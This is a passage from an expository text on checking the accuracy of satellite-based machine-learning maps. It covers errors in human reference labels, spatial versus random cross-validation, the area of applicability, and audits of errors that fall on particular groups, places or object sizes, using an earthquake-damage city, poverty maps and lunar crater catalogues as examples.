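For the US land-cover project, two people independently labelled 2,952 randomly chosen 30-metre pixels for every year from 1984 to 2016. Both used the same written definitions and images. Pengra and colleagues found that the two labels agreed 88% of the time. Agreement was 94% for water but only 46% for land disturbed by events such as fire or logging, the class most like earthquake damage.

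With training and feedback, agreement on disturbed land rose from 34% in the first batch of pixels to 51% in the last, but overall agreement hardly changed. Some differences came from individual habits. In one batch, a reader used the wetland label 98 times, while others looking at the same places used it 269 times.

If two readers make unrelated mistakes and rarely give the same wrong answer, 88% agreement implies that each is right about 94% of the time, because 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.88. They could be less accurate if they tend to make the same mistakes. Pengra, Stehman and Horton (2020), in *Land Change Monitoring, Assessment, and Projection (LCMAP) Version 1.0 Annual Land Cover*, report that the finished map agreed with the reference labels 82.5% of the time. A map that was really 88% accurate would get about this score if the labels were 94% accurate and their errors were unrelated to the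 map's. The map's true accuracy is uncertain, partly because senior readers corrected some labels before the comparison. The map and the readers may also share mistakes, since both relied mainly on Landsat satellite images.

Agreement between readers is easier to measure than accuracy, because measuring accuracy requires field visits. *The effects of imperfect reference data on remote sensing-assisted estimators* (McRoberts, Stehman and colleagues, 2018) compares readers' labels with field data from a forest inventory in Minnesota. Three experienced readers labelled the inventory plots as forest or not from aerial photographs with one-metre pixels. They were right 84–98% of the time, depending on the reader and the type of plot. Some of the apparent errors may be real changes, because the photographs were at least four years older than the field visits.

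The researchers then estimated forest area from the majority label at each plot. When one map supplied the strata, the estimate was 73.8% forest, compared with 72.3% from the field data; with another map, the figures were 65.8% and 66.8%. Visual labels worked well here, but telling forest from open land is fairly easy. McRoberts and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which 12 professionals identified broad groups of tree species from aerial photographs, and their labels matched the field data only 31–79% of the time.

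There is less evidence about buildings. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025), which compares damage labels from drone and satellite images, found no earlier work that checked people's image labels against each other or against inspections on the ground. Two earlier studies had compared automated labels with inspections, and one had only 172 inspected buildings.

Foody traces even the 85% accuracy target partly to a wish to match earlier US maps that people had made by interpreting aerial photographs.

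### Errors in the training labels

People usually make the training labels by eye as well. Elmes, Alemohammad and colleagues (2020), in *Accounting for Training Data Error in Machine Learning Applied to Earth Observations*, report that mapmakers often treat these labels as accurate, although they almost always contain errors. These errors can pass into the map unnoticed, especially if people made the training and reference labels the same way.

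The loss function shows how this happens. Take a group of buildings that look alike to the network, and let $q$ be the share that analysts have labelled as destroyed. If the network gives them all the score $p$ for "destroyed", the average penalty is

$$-q \log p - (1-q) \log (1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Training therefore pushes the score towards the share of labels, whatever the true share is.

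Suppose the roofs in this group have dropped slightly, and 60% of the buildings are destroyed. Training on correct labels would push the network's score for the group towards 0.60, above the agency's threshold of 0.5. Analysts who recognise only a quarter of the destroyed buildings would label 15% of the group as destroyed, so training on their labels would push the score towards 0.15. The network would learn to treat a slightly dropped roof as a sign that a building is standing, even though it is a useful sign of collapse. By contrast, random mistakes in 5% of the labels would only lower the score from 0.60 to 0.59, and the network would still flag these buildings.

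If the same analysts then label the test buildings, they will mark most of the group as standing, so the network will appear to be right about those buildings. More training labels of the same kind will make the network repeat the analysts' mistake more consistently.

### Blind and repeated labelling

Labelling buildings without seeing the network's answer guards against automation bias, as it does in any visual check of the map. Stehman and Foody ask assessors to report whether readers worked this way and whether they knew how the sample was divided. A reader who knows that half the sampled buildings came from the flagged group may expect about 500 destroyed buildings, when the correct number is 420, and label doubtful cases accordingly. Hiding this information takes some organisation but no extra visits.

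Using several readers per building reduces unrelated mistakes. If three readers each make unrelated mistakes on 5% of buildings, the majority is wrong on only 0.7%, and the estimated total falls from 15,440 to about 12,160, much closer to 11,600. But this triples the reading, which can be slow. The US project gave each reader about 60 hours to label 100 to 200 pixels, or 18 to 36 minutes per pixel, and each pixel required a history of more than 30 years. According to USGS's *Pixel by Pixel*, the labelling took five years, and one reader withdrew because of frequent headaches.

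Extra readers help much less if they make the same mistakes. McRoberts and colleagues simulated a region where the true forest share was 82% and each reader was 90% accurate. With one reader, the estimate averaged about 76%. With seven readers, it averaged 82% if their errors were unrelated, but only 77% if their errors had a correlation of 0.75. In the earthquake city, seven people looking at the same intact roof would probably all label the building as standing.

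The rule for settling disagreements can also favour the map. Pengra and colleagues describe a 1999 assessment of a global map in which three experts read each sampled pixel. The assessors removed a pixel if the map's label was wrong and the experts also disagreed with each other, which eliminated about half of the apparent errors. If a map had 300 apparent errors in 1,000 pixels, dropping 150 of them would raise its measured accuracy from 70% to 82%. A similar bias arises if readers recheck only the pixels where their label differs from the map's, because any change they make can only increase agreement.

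### Other sensors and field visits

Better images can improve the reference labels if they show damage that the original images miss. *DamageCAT* (2025) tested a network on satellite images with 0.4-metre pixels and found that it identified structural collapse better than roof damage. The study recommends adding images taken at an angle or from the street. These could also show a crushed ground floor, which sharper images from directly overhead would not. Drones can photograph the sampled buildings, as Stehman and Foody suggest for places that are dangerous to reach on foot, but the agency needs pilots, permission to fly and suitable weather.

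More images of the same kind may add little. In the US project, agreement between readers rose by only about one percentage point after 2000, when more and better images became available.

Field visits to part of the sample can correct for destruction the expert fails to see, at a lower cost than visiting every building. Suppose crews visit the five unflagged buildings that the expert labelled as destroyed, and a random 100 of the 495 labelled as standing. On average, they will find that three of those 100 are destroyed. Each of the three represents 4.95 buildings in the sample, and therefore about 890 in the city, for a total of about 2,670. Adding the 900 buildings represented by the expert's five gives an estimate of about 3,600 missed buildings.

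These visits would take one crew about five days instead of the 25 needed for all 500 unflagged buildings. But the interval for the citywide total would be about ±3,100, nearly twice as wide as with a full set of visits, and the crew would have a 3% chance of finding none of the hidden collapses. Visiting only the buildings that the expert found doubtful would take even less time, but the expert probably had no doubts about the intact roofs.

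### Correcting the estimate for wrong labels

If the agency knows how accurate its reader is, it can rearrange the earlier formula to recover the true share:

$$p = \frac{q - (1 - b)}{a + b - 1}$$

For the reader who is right 95% of the time, this turns 8.6% back into 4%, or 3,600 missed buildings. But the result is sensitive to the assumed accuracy. Assuming 94% would give about 2,660 missed buildings, and assuming 96% would give 4,500.

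The correction also has to use the expert's accuracy on the buildings that the network did not flag. The expert who misses destroyed buildings with intact roofs recognises 77% of all destroyed buildings in the city, but only 25% of those that the network missed. Using 77% for the unflagged buildings would put the estimate at about 1,170 missed buildings instead of 3,600. The agency would need field visits or images from another angle to find the 25% figure.

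Latent class analysis can be used to estimate the readers' error rates without knowing the truth, by finding the rates that best explain how often several readers agree and disagree about the same places. Its simplest form assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, so if every reader calls a building undamaged because its roof is intact, their agreement counts as evidence that they are right. Foody notes that some versions allow for related errors, but these need further assumptions about how the errors are related.

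Wrong labels also affect the margin of error. McRoberts and colleagues estimate this by simulating the whole assessment $R$ times with new reading mistakes each time. They combine the variance between simulations with the average sampling variance within them:

$$\text{Var} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{R}\right) V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}$$

For one of the Minnesota maps, this raised the standard error from 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, a factor of 2.3. This increase may overstate the effect of reading mistakes. In the simulations, the method raised the standard error by a factor of about 1.4 even when the majority of seven readers was almost always right. Each simulation also draws new true classes for the sampled places, so ordinary sampling variation appears to enter both terms. Counting the same variance twice would multiply the standard error by $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, even if the readers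 made no mistakes.

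## Testing the model in places unlike its training data

Even perfect labels describe only the places where someone collected them, and those places are often close together. Suppose analysts in the earthquake city labelled 4,000 buildings in eight districts, and the network then mapped the whole city. Until crews visit a random sample of the city's buildings, the agency can test the network only on these 4,000. The network's score will depend heavily on which of them the agency holds back for the test.

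### Why nearby test points flatter a model

Houses on the same street often have the same kind of roof, went through similar shaking and appear in the same satellite image. Statisticians use the term spatial autocorrelation for this tendency of nearby places to resemble each other, and they measure it by comparing pairs of places. If $z_i$ is the value at place $i$, and $N_h$ pairs of places are about a distance $h$ apart, the semivariance is

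$$\gamma(h) = \frac{1}{2N_h} \sum_{(i,j)} (z_i - z_j)^2$$

It is small for close pairs and usually rises with distance until it levels off at a distance called the range. Beyond the range, the value at one place is little help in predicting the value at the other.

Random cross-validation, a common way to test a model, splits the labels at random into, say, ten groups called folds. It trains the model on nine folds, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test set. In the earthquake city, almost every test building would have a neighbour in the training data. The network could score well by learning what goes with damage on those streets, such as haze or a type of roof. That score may not hold for most buildings in the city, because they have no labelled neighbour.

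Say the network finds 83% of the destroyed buildings in the eight labelled districts and 63% of those elsewhere. Random cross-validation would report about 83%. If 30% of the city's destroyed buildings are in the labelled districts, the true producer's accuracy is

$$0.3 \times 83\% + 0.7 \times 63\% = 69\%$$

### Holding out blocks, clusters and countries

Spatial cross-validation keeps the test places away from the training places. The mapmaker estimates the range of the autocorrelation, then divides the area into blocks at least that wide. The model trains on the labels in all the blocks but one and predicts the labels in the remaining block. The mapmaker repeats this with each block held out once, then combines the errors.

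A test place at the edge of a block can still be close to training data in the next block. One remedy is to test a single place at a time and remove all training data within a chosen radius of it. This gives precise control over the distance but requires retraining the model for every test place, which is rarely practical with a deep network.

Blocks can also follow real boundaries, such as districts, cities or countries. Holding out whole countries is the hardest of these tests, and it suits a map that will cover countries without labels. Each test then includes differences in building styles, farming and survey methods as well as distance. Labels from five countries give only five scores, and one unusual country can change the average a lot, so it is better to report all five.

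### Forest biomass in central Africa

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known demonstration of the difference in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They combined forest inventory measurements of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries into about 60,000 squares, each a kilometre wide. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees, to predict the weight of living trees per hectare from satellite, climate and terrain data.

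Biomass was autocorrelated up to about 120 kilometres. The researchers compared ten random folds with 44 spatial clusters, each up to 150 kilometres across.

| Test | Variation accounted for | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 53% | 56.5 |
| Spatial clusters | 14% | 77.5 |
| Predicting the average everywhere | none | 82 |

In the spatial test, the model was barely better than a map with the same value everywhere. The researchers also tested the model on single squares after removing the training data around them. With no training data within 50 kilometres, the model accounted for about 15% of the variation. When the nearest training data was more than 100 kilometres away, it accounted for almost none.

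A second model, given only each square's coordinates, did about as well as the first at every distance. The satellite and climate data had apparently helped mainly by revealing where a square was. When Ploton and colleagues used the same data to predict coordinates, the typical error was only 25 kilometres. A standard check for leftover spatial patterns in the model's errors found nothing wrong.

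The study is several years old, and a deep network might have scored differently on the same data. But random folds put test places next to training places whatever the model. Newer models that use embeddings, such as the AlphaEarth canopy height model trained only on Europe, have also performed poorly far from their labels.

*Mapping on a Budget* (Betti, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) simulated surveys that covered only part of a country, then tested simple models built on image embeddings at random places across the whole country. A model trained on 500 labelled places from two of Togo's five regions accounted for 9% of the variation in soil acidity on average. With 2,000 places from ten Indian states, the model accounted for 13% of the variation in household consumption. These scores are low partly because soil acidity and household consumption are hard to see from above. Even the best samples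 in the study gave 23% in Togo and 39% in India. Neither result compares random with spatial folds for the same model, so they don't show how much a test on random folds would have overstated its accuracy.

### The case against spatial cross-validation

A test can also be too hard. If the earthquake agency holds out one labelled district at a time, it may get a score near 63%. That score applies to districts without labels, but the map as a whole finds 69%.

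Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth so they could calculate a model's real error everywhere. They then drew 500 training squares, trained a random forest and estimated its error in several ways. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling designs.

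When the training squares were spread over the whole area, random cross-validation was nearly right and both spatial methods overstated the error. When the squares were in clusters, random cross-validation understated the error, while the spatial methods still overstated it. A separate random sample of the area estimated the error correctly on average in every case.

This is partly because the strictest spatial test was a much harder task than making the map. The area covers about 1.5 million square kilometres, so with 500 randomly placed training squares, an average place is only about 28 kilometres from the nearest one. That test removed all training data within 350 kilometres of the test place.

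Wadoux and colleagues conclude that the model should be tested on a probability sample of the area, which remains valid even when test places happen to lie near training places. They also see an unresolvable conflict in spatial cross-validation, because separating test from training data forces the model to predict in conditions it may never have seen.

However, their results don't justify the 53% from central Africa, because the inventory plots there were in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and their experiment found random cross-validation too optimistic for such samples. They and a colleague returned to the problem in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). The accuracy of the central African map as a whole probably lies between the two scores, depending on how much of it is far from any plot.

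The dispute is partly about what to measure. An agency deciding whether to use this year's map of its own city needs to know the map's average accuracy. If it wants to know whether the network will work in another city, testing on whole cities held out of training is closer to the right test, and a random sample of the first city can't replace it.

### When nobody can draw the sample

A probability sample is often unavailable because the labels come from old surveys and crews can't reach parts of the area. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) recommends making the test about as hard as predicting the map. The software measures how far each place on the map is from the nearest training place, then searches for cross-validation folds in which the test places are at similar distances from their nearest training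 places.

The researchers use the Wasserstein distance to compare two sets of distances from places on a map to the nearest label. For two lists of equal length, it is the average gap between entries of the same rank.

| Folds | Distances from test places to training data (km) | Average gap from 1, 2, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 |
| Large blocks | 6, 8, 10 | 4.0 |
| Matched | 1, 3, 8 | 0.7 |

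The matched folds contain easy and hard predictions in roughly the same proportions as the map. Another approach is to keep the existing folds and weight each test result. The earthquake agency could weight 83% and 63% by the shares of destroyed buildings in labelled and unlabelled districts, although it would have to estimate those shares.

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with two more sampling designs, one moderately uneven and one in which the model had to predict a new region. Matched folds gave reliable estimates in every case except the new region, where all three kinds of cross-validation overestimated the model's accuracy. No split of the labelled area can reproduce conditions that don't occur in it. The evidence comes from one area and one type of model, a random forest, and Linnenbrink helped develop the matching method. The researchers say that only a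 probability sample can guarantee an unbiased estimate.

### The area of applicability

No cross-validation score holds everywhere, but a mapmaker can mark where a score is likely to hold. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, call this region the area of applicability. The method, mentioned earlier as a way to flag unfamiliar pixels, compares places by features such as rainfall or roof height rather than by location.

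The software subtracts each feature's average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation, so that metres and degrees become comparable. It then multiplies each feature by its importance to the model, for example how much the error grows when someone shuffles that feature's values. If $d_k$ is the distance in this weighted space from place $k$ to the nearest training place, and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between pairs of training places, the dissimilarity index is

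$$\text{DI}_k = \frac{d_k}{\bar{d}}$$

Suppose a damage model has two features, building height and roof brightness, and only four training buildings. Two are 6 metres tall and two are 12, and at each height one roof is dark (0.2) and one is bright (0.4). The averages are 9 metres and 0.3, and the standard deviations are 3 metres and 0.1. If height has an importance of 2 and brightness 1.5, the four buildings form a rectangle in the weighted space with sides of 4 and 3 and diagonals of 5. The average distance between two buildings is therefore 4.

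| New building | Position in weighted space | Distance to nearest training building | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 metres tall, bright roof | (1, 1.5) | 1 | 0.25 |
| 18 metres tall, bright roof | (6, 1.5) | 4 | 1.00 |

The threshold comes from the training data. The software calculates the same index for each training building, but measures to the nearest one in a different fold, because cross-validation predicts each building using a model trained only on the other folds. If each of the four buildings is its own fold, the nearest other building is always 3 away, so all four have an index of 0.75, which becomes the threshold. The 10.5-metre building's index is below the threshold and the 18-metre building's is above it, so the mapmaker would keep the prediction for the first and mask the second.

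Real training data give a range of values, so Meyer and Pebesma tried several cut-offs on 972 simulated maps and chose the value that 95% of training places fall below. Their 2021 version instead sets the cut-off at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, according to *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software package for checking spatial models. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes another package, which also counts nearby training places because a single odd training place can make a whole group of new places look familiar.

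For one simulated map of Europe, with values between 0 and 1, cross-validation estimated a typical error of 0.08. The real error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The spread of predictions across the random forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, didn't match the pattern of real errors. The trees can give similar predictions that are all wrong, as can repeated training runs.

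The mask also makes an overly optimistic test less misleading, because it shows how much of the map the reported error applies to. With clustered training data, random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021 and holding out clusters gave 0.039. Each figure was roughly right within its own mask, but the mask for the lower figure covered a considerably smaller area around the clusters.

These results come from simulations in which the features almost completely determined the answer. In real damage mapping, a model can still make errors where the index is low, such as the missed collapses under intact roofs. It might also be right where the index is high, for example when an unusually tall building has obviously collapsed.

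### Building heights worldwide

These problems arise in GlobalBuildingAtlas, a current global map. *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes outlines for 2.75 billion buildings and heights for 2.68 billion of them. UN-SPIDER, the UN programme on satellite data for disasters, presents the dataset in an article also titled *GlobalBuildingAtlas* as useful for risk work, where building size and height help people estimate exposure and economic losses.

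A deep network predicted the heights from single satellite images with 3-metre pixels. It was trained on laser measurements from 168 city areas, mostly in North America, Europe and Oceania, where governments publish such data. The team had no laser measurements from Africa.

The team checked the heights against government building data from 28 cities on five continents. The root mean square error was 1.5 metres in Oceania, 4.1 in Europe, 5.3 in North America, 5.9 in Asia and 8.9 (about three storeys) in South America. The cities were places with available data rather than a probability sample of each continent, so errors elsewhere could be larger or smaller.

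Zhu and colleagues had no reference heights for Africa, which has about 540 million of the mapped buildings, or one in five. They argue that the African heights are probably acceptable because results were satisfactory in South America, where training data were also scarce. But South America had the largest error of the five continents, and results from one continent with little training data are weak evidence about another. The team acknowledges that the model may transfer poorly to African cities.

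Dividing the mapped volume of African buildings by their mapped area gives an average height of only about 3 metres. Errors in metres may be small there because the buildings are low, but even an error of 1.5 metres, as in Oceania, would be half the average height. The team reports that building volume per person in Niger is 0.36% of Finland's. Doubling every height in Niger would barely change that contrast, but it could easily change a comparison between two neighbouring African countries.

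For building counts, the team estimated the uncertainty in Africa by applying the lowest and highest ratios of mapped to real buildings from the other continents. This gives a range of about 450 to 780 million African buildings. A similar range for height would run from 1.5 to 8.9 metres, but Africa is not guaranteed to fall within it.

The dataset includes an uncertainty value for each height, based on how much up to four overlapping predictions differ. These predictions all come from the same network, so their agreement is weak evidence that a height is right. A stronger check would be to retrain the network without data from one continent and test it there. Measuring a random sample of buildings in several African cities would be better still and give the first direct estimate of the error in those cities.

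### Choosing where to collect new labels

The dissimilarity index can also guide fieldwork, because it is highest in the places the training data cover worst. Meyer and Pebesma point out that a mapmaker can calculate how a proposed set of new sites would enlarge the area of applicability before anyone visits them. The calculation needs only the sites' features and the importance weights.

Collecting labels in the field adds the cost of traveling to each site. *Mapping on a Budget* addresses this cost for Togo's agriculture ministry, which surveys about 2,000 households a year and planned to pay for extra ones to improve a satellite-based map. People labeling images on a screen can work in rounds, with the model choosing each new batch, but field surveyors usually need their whole route in advance.

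Betti and colleagues divide the country into groups, either by administrative region or by how similar the satellite images look. If group $g$ covers a share $\gamma_g$ of the country and has $n_g$ labels out of a total of $n$, they choose the affordable sites that minimise

$$\lambda \sum_g \frac{\gamma_g}{\sqrt{n_g}} + \frac{1-\lambda}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first term rewards coverage of every group and the second rewards the total number of labels. The setting $\lambda$ balances the two, and the researchers used 0.5.

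Suppose lowland and highland each cover half a country, with 400 labels in the lowland and 25 in the highland. The sum in the first term is 0.125. Adding 75 lowland labels lowers it only to 0.123, while adding 75 highland labels lowers it to 0.075. If highland visits cost twice as much, the budget for 75 lowland labels covers only 37 highland labels, but these still lower the sum to 0.089.

The researchers tested this by hiding most of the labels in existing data and simulating the purchase of some of them. In Togo, with the largest budget, adding sites in the regions already surveyed raised the share of variation accounted for from 9% to 15%. Picking new clusters at random raised it to 20%, and choosing them by image group raised it to 23%. In India, with a mid-sized budget, the share was 18% for the regions already surveyed, 29% for random clusters, 28% for image groups and 33% for groups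 based on states. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence for spreading out the sites is stronger than the evidence for any particular method of choosing them. Buying the cheapest labels often gave the worst results.

In the earthquake city, the agency could use this approach to choose which districts its analysts label next. But because those districts would be chosen for being unlike the training data, using their labels as an ordinary test set would make the network look worse than it is across the city. The agency should draw the random sample for testing first and keep those buildings out of training.

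## Finding errors that fall on particular groups, places or sizes

A citywide average can hide errors that fall mostly on one group of residents, as in the earlier case of the hillside district. Suppose instead that the earthquake city has 6,000 buildings in informal settlements (dense neighbourhoods built without official plans), and that these include half of the 3,600 destroyed buildings the map missed.

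| | Informal settlements | Elsewhere | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 6,000 | 94,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged and destroyed | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 85,000 | 90,000 |
| Not flagged but destroyed | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| User's accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Producer's accuracy | 31% | 80% | 69% |
| Overall accuracy | 67% | 96% | 94% |

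Among the buildings that the map shows as standing, 36% of those in the settlements are destroyed, compared with about 2% elsewhere. The citywide score hides this because it weights each group by its size. If group $g$ has a share $w_g$ of the buildings and an error rate $E_g$, the overall error rate is

$$E = \sum_g w_g E_g = 0.06 \times 33.3\% + 0.94 \times 3.8\% = 5.6\%$$

A map that was wrong about every building in the settlements would still be 90% accurate overall. Crews who visited only flagged buildings wouldn't notice a problem, because user's accuracy is 80% in both areas.

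### Sampling a group on purpose

If the agency draws 500 unflagged buildings at random, about 28 will be in the settlements, and crews will find on average that ten of those are destroyed. The 95% interval for the share destroyed then runs from about 18% to 54%, or 900 to 2,700 missed buildings. The agency would know that the settlements were worse off, but not how many households need tents.

The agency can fix this by making the settlements a separate stratum and giving them 100 of the 500 visits. This shrinks the margin of error there from ±18 percentage points to about ±9.5. It also makes the citywide total more precise (about ±1,340 buildings instead of ±1,600), as the earlier stratum of buildings near the threshold did. A margin of ±5 points in the settlements would take about 350 visits.

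Each group the agency wants to report on separately needs its own sample, so ten groups at 100 visits each would take 1,000 visits. The agency also has to think of the groups before drawing the samples.

### Matched villages in India

An auditor needs a baseline for judging a group's errors. Poverty models, like the tree-height maps described earlier, tend to produce estimates that are too close to the average, so they will overestimate the wealth of a poorer-than-average group even if they treat it the same as every other group.

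Kondmann and Zhu dealt with this by comparing villages that were alike in other respects. Their data covered 525,255 Indian villages. They trained a linear regression and a random forest to predict each village's poverty rate from its brightness at night and its coordinates, using 20 of India's 36 states and territories for training and making predictions for the rest. They then matched each village that had an above-median share of people from scheduled tribes with the most similar village from the other half, based on latitude, longitude, poverty, electrification and population. They did the same for scheduled castes.

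If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted poverty rate and $y$ the actual one, the audit measures

$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\hat{y} - y) \text{ in the group} - \text{average of } (\hat{y} - y) \text{ in its matches}$$

The difference, $\Delta$, was just over one percentage point for scheduled tribes and about a third of a point in the other direction for scheduled castes. The model can understate a group's poverty even when $\Delta$ is positive. If tribal villages and their matches all have a true poverty rate of 50%, and the model predicts 41% for the tribal villages and 40% for their matches, $\Delta$ is one point although the model understates poverty in both.

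The electricity predictions fit the same pattern. For scheduled tribes, the predicted electrification rate was 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than for the matches, and for scheduled castes it was 0.1 to 0.3 points higher. Villages with many tribal residents apparently give off less light than equally poor villages elsewhere, which Kondmann and Zhu suggest may be because they receive less public investment. Scheduled castes are spread more evenly across the country, and light from wealthier neighbours may spill into their villages on the satellite's coarse images. Because both models were biased in the same direction, the researchers think the bias probably comes from the data, so a more flexible model wouldn't easily remove it.

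An aid programme based on these predictions would slightly favour tribal villages over other equally poor villages and slightly disadvantage villages with many scheduled-caste residents. The results are highly statistically significant, but with 78,990 villages in the comparison even a tiny difference would be. More than half of India's villages have no tribal residents, so the above-median group probably includes some villages with only a few, which may dilute the effect. The "actual" poverty rates are also estimates, which economists made by converting census records of what households owned into consumption. If that conversion works differently for tribal households, part of the measured bias could come from the reference data.

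### Towns and countryside in ten countries

In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) examined whether such maps can tell rich from poor within towns and within the countryside, or mainly distinguish towns from countryside. They used surveys from Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. A shallow network with random, untrained filters summarised the satellite images as 4,000 numbers, and a weighted sum of these numbers predicted wealth. In each country, they fitted the weights of this sum on a random 75% of the regions, tested the predictions on the rest, and repeated this 100 times.

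They also simulated an aid programme that selects the 20% of regions with the lowest predicted wealth. The table gives the range across the ten countries.

| | Whole country | Urban areas only | Rural areas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual wealth | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
| Share of the poorest fifth that the programme selects | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

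In every country, the correlation was lower by more than 0.09 in at least one of the two kinds of area. Part of the drop is arithmetic. Suppose three villages have wealth scores of 1, 2 and 3, and three towns have scores of 7, 8 and 9. A map that gives every village a 2 and every town an 8 accounts for 93% of the variation among the six places, but none of the variation among the villages or among the towns. Its errors are never larger than one point, so it works for comparing a village with a town, but it can't help anyone choose between two villages.

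Developers of machine-learning poverty maps tend to report the national figure for accuracy. According to the World Bank, they typically validate a map by calculating how much of the variation in survey estimates it explains, and often cite a high value as proof of quality. A government that runs a programme only in rural areas would need the figure for rural areas.

The simulated national programme also divided aid unfairly between town and countryside. In eight countries, rural areas got 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than if the programme had used the survey data. Aiken and colleagues attribute this mainly to predictions being pulled towards the average, which makes poor rural places look richer than they are. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas got 2 to 3 points too much. Wealth follows the urban–rural divide less closely there, and a model that treats buildings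 and roads as signs of wealth will miss poor people in cities.

To check whether any inaccurate data would have the same effect, the researchers added random noise to the survey's wealth figures until they were as inaccurate as the satellite predictions. In most countries, the noisy data were biased in the same direction as the predictions, often more strongly. In the Philippines and the United States, the noisy data were biased in the opposite direction, so the prediction errors there seem to come from something specific to the satellite model.

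If a model overstates rural wealth by 0.2 on average and understates urban wealth by 0.3, the obvious correction is to subtract 0.2 from every rural prediction and add 0.3 to every urban one. This often brought the division of aid closer to what the survey data would have given. But in the Philippines and the United States, where the programme already selected too many rural areas, it could make the imbalance worse. It also can't change how places rank within rural or urban areas, because every prediction in a group shifts by the same amount. Setting a separate cut-off for each group worked better and brought the division of aid close to the survey-based one.

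In *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026) looked at places that surveys never reached. They found that models in East Africa overestimated welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places that depend on a single economic sector, and tended to underestimate it in wealthier, urban and more diverse economies. Methods that take location into account improved overall accuracy but made little difference where the models had done worst, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have thought the problem was getting smaller.

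### Craters of different sizes

Errors can also depend on the size of the object. Planetary scientists estimate the age of a surface by counting its impact craters, since older surfaces have collected more. They count craters of different sizes separately, so a catalogue has to be accurate at the sizes a study uses.

*A Comparison of Lunar AI-based Crater Databases Using Uniform Criteria* (Robbins and Hoover, 2026) compared eight automated catalogues of the Moon's craters, not all of them produced by neural networks, with one that Robbins had compiled by hand over several years. The published scores weren't comparable because each catalogue's makers had used their own rule for deciding when a detected crater matched a real one. Robbins and Hoover applied the same rules to all eight.

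Their strictest rule allows an error of 5% in position and 10% in diameter. For a crater 10 kilometres across, the centre can be off by about half a kilometre and the diameter has to be roughly 9 to 11 kilometres. A common alternative in computer vision divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover, and often accepts anything above 0.5. If the software puts the centre in the right place but gives a diameter of 7.5 kilometres, the score is

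$$\frac{7.5^2}{10^2} \approx 0.56$$

and the crater counts as a match even though its diameter is 25% too small. Such errors add up when they lean one way. If the number of craters above a given size falls with the square of that size, making every crater 10% too wide raises the count by 21%, and the surface looks older than it is.

The Southwest Research Institute, where both researchers work, reports that nearly all the catalogues with published scores did worse under the strict rule, some by more than a factor of ten (SwRI, 2026). One catalogue, by La Grassa and colleagues, had a published precision (also called user's accuracy) of about 85%. Under the strict rule, its precision peaked at about 55%, for craters 60 to 80 kilometres across. For craters of 6 to 8 kilometres, the caption to the researchers' graph gives two figures, 25% and 10%, both far below the published one. The Brighter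 Side's *AI can quickly spot and catalog lunar craters* reports that newer catalogues were not clearly better than older ones. One of the stronger catalogues dated from 2014, and people had checked every crater in it by hand.

But the strict rule is demanding. It allows one standard deviation of the differences between expert crater counters, so if those differences follow a bell curve, about a third of an expert's own measurements would fall outside each limit, and a second expert would score well below 100%. Robbins and Hoover also varied both tolerances from 0 to 50% and found that most catalogues' scores drop steeply as the tolerances approach zero, the range where the strict rule lies. A study that needs only rough positions could use a catalogue that fails the strict rule. Robbins also made the reference catalogue, so repeating the comparison with someone else's would be useful. That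 may take a while, because *SomBench* (2026), a new benchmark for lunar science, also uses his catalogue as its main source of craters.

Earlier crater detectors for Mars did worse on small craters. *Automated crater detection on Mars using deep learning* (2019) describes one that found 74% of craters wider than 6 kilometres but less than 10% of all the craters in the test. *Comparison of automated crater catalogs for Mars* (2023) found that all four catalogues it examined got worse as craters approached the size of a pixel. One catalogue left out all of the roughly 100,000 craters smaller than 3.5 kilometres, which lowered its recall (or producer's accuracy) at every latitude and longitude. A map of its errors would have made the catalogue look poor everywhere, even though the problem was with small craters.

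The earthquake agency could run the same kind of check on its sampled buildings, sorting them by floor area. If the network misses mostly small houses, the settlements may have a high miss rate because their houses are small, and small houses in other districts would need attention too.

### Searching for weak groups automatically

Unlike these audits, which all began with a group that someone had in mind, slice discovery tries to find groups that nobody has named. The software takes test cases with known answers and looks for clusters of similar cases that the model often gets wrong. A person then looks at each cluster, or slice, and tries to say what its members have in common.

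*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known version. For each case $i$ it uses the embedding $z_i$, the true label $y_i$ and the model's answer $\hat{y}_i$. It then looks for slices $S_1, S_2, \dots$ that make the data as probable as possible:

$$\prod_i \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

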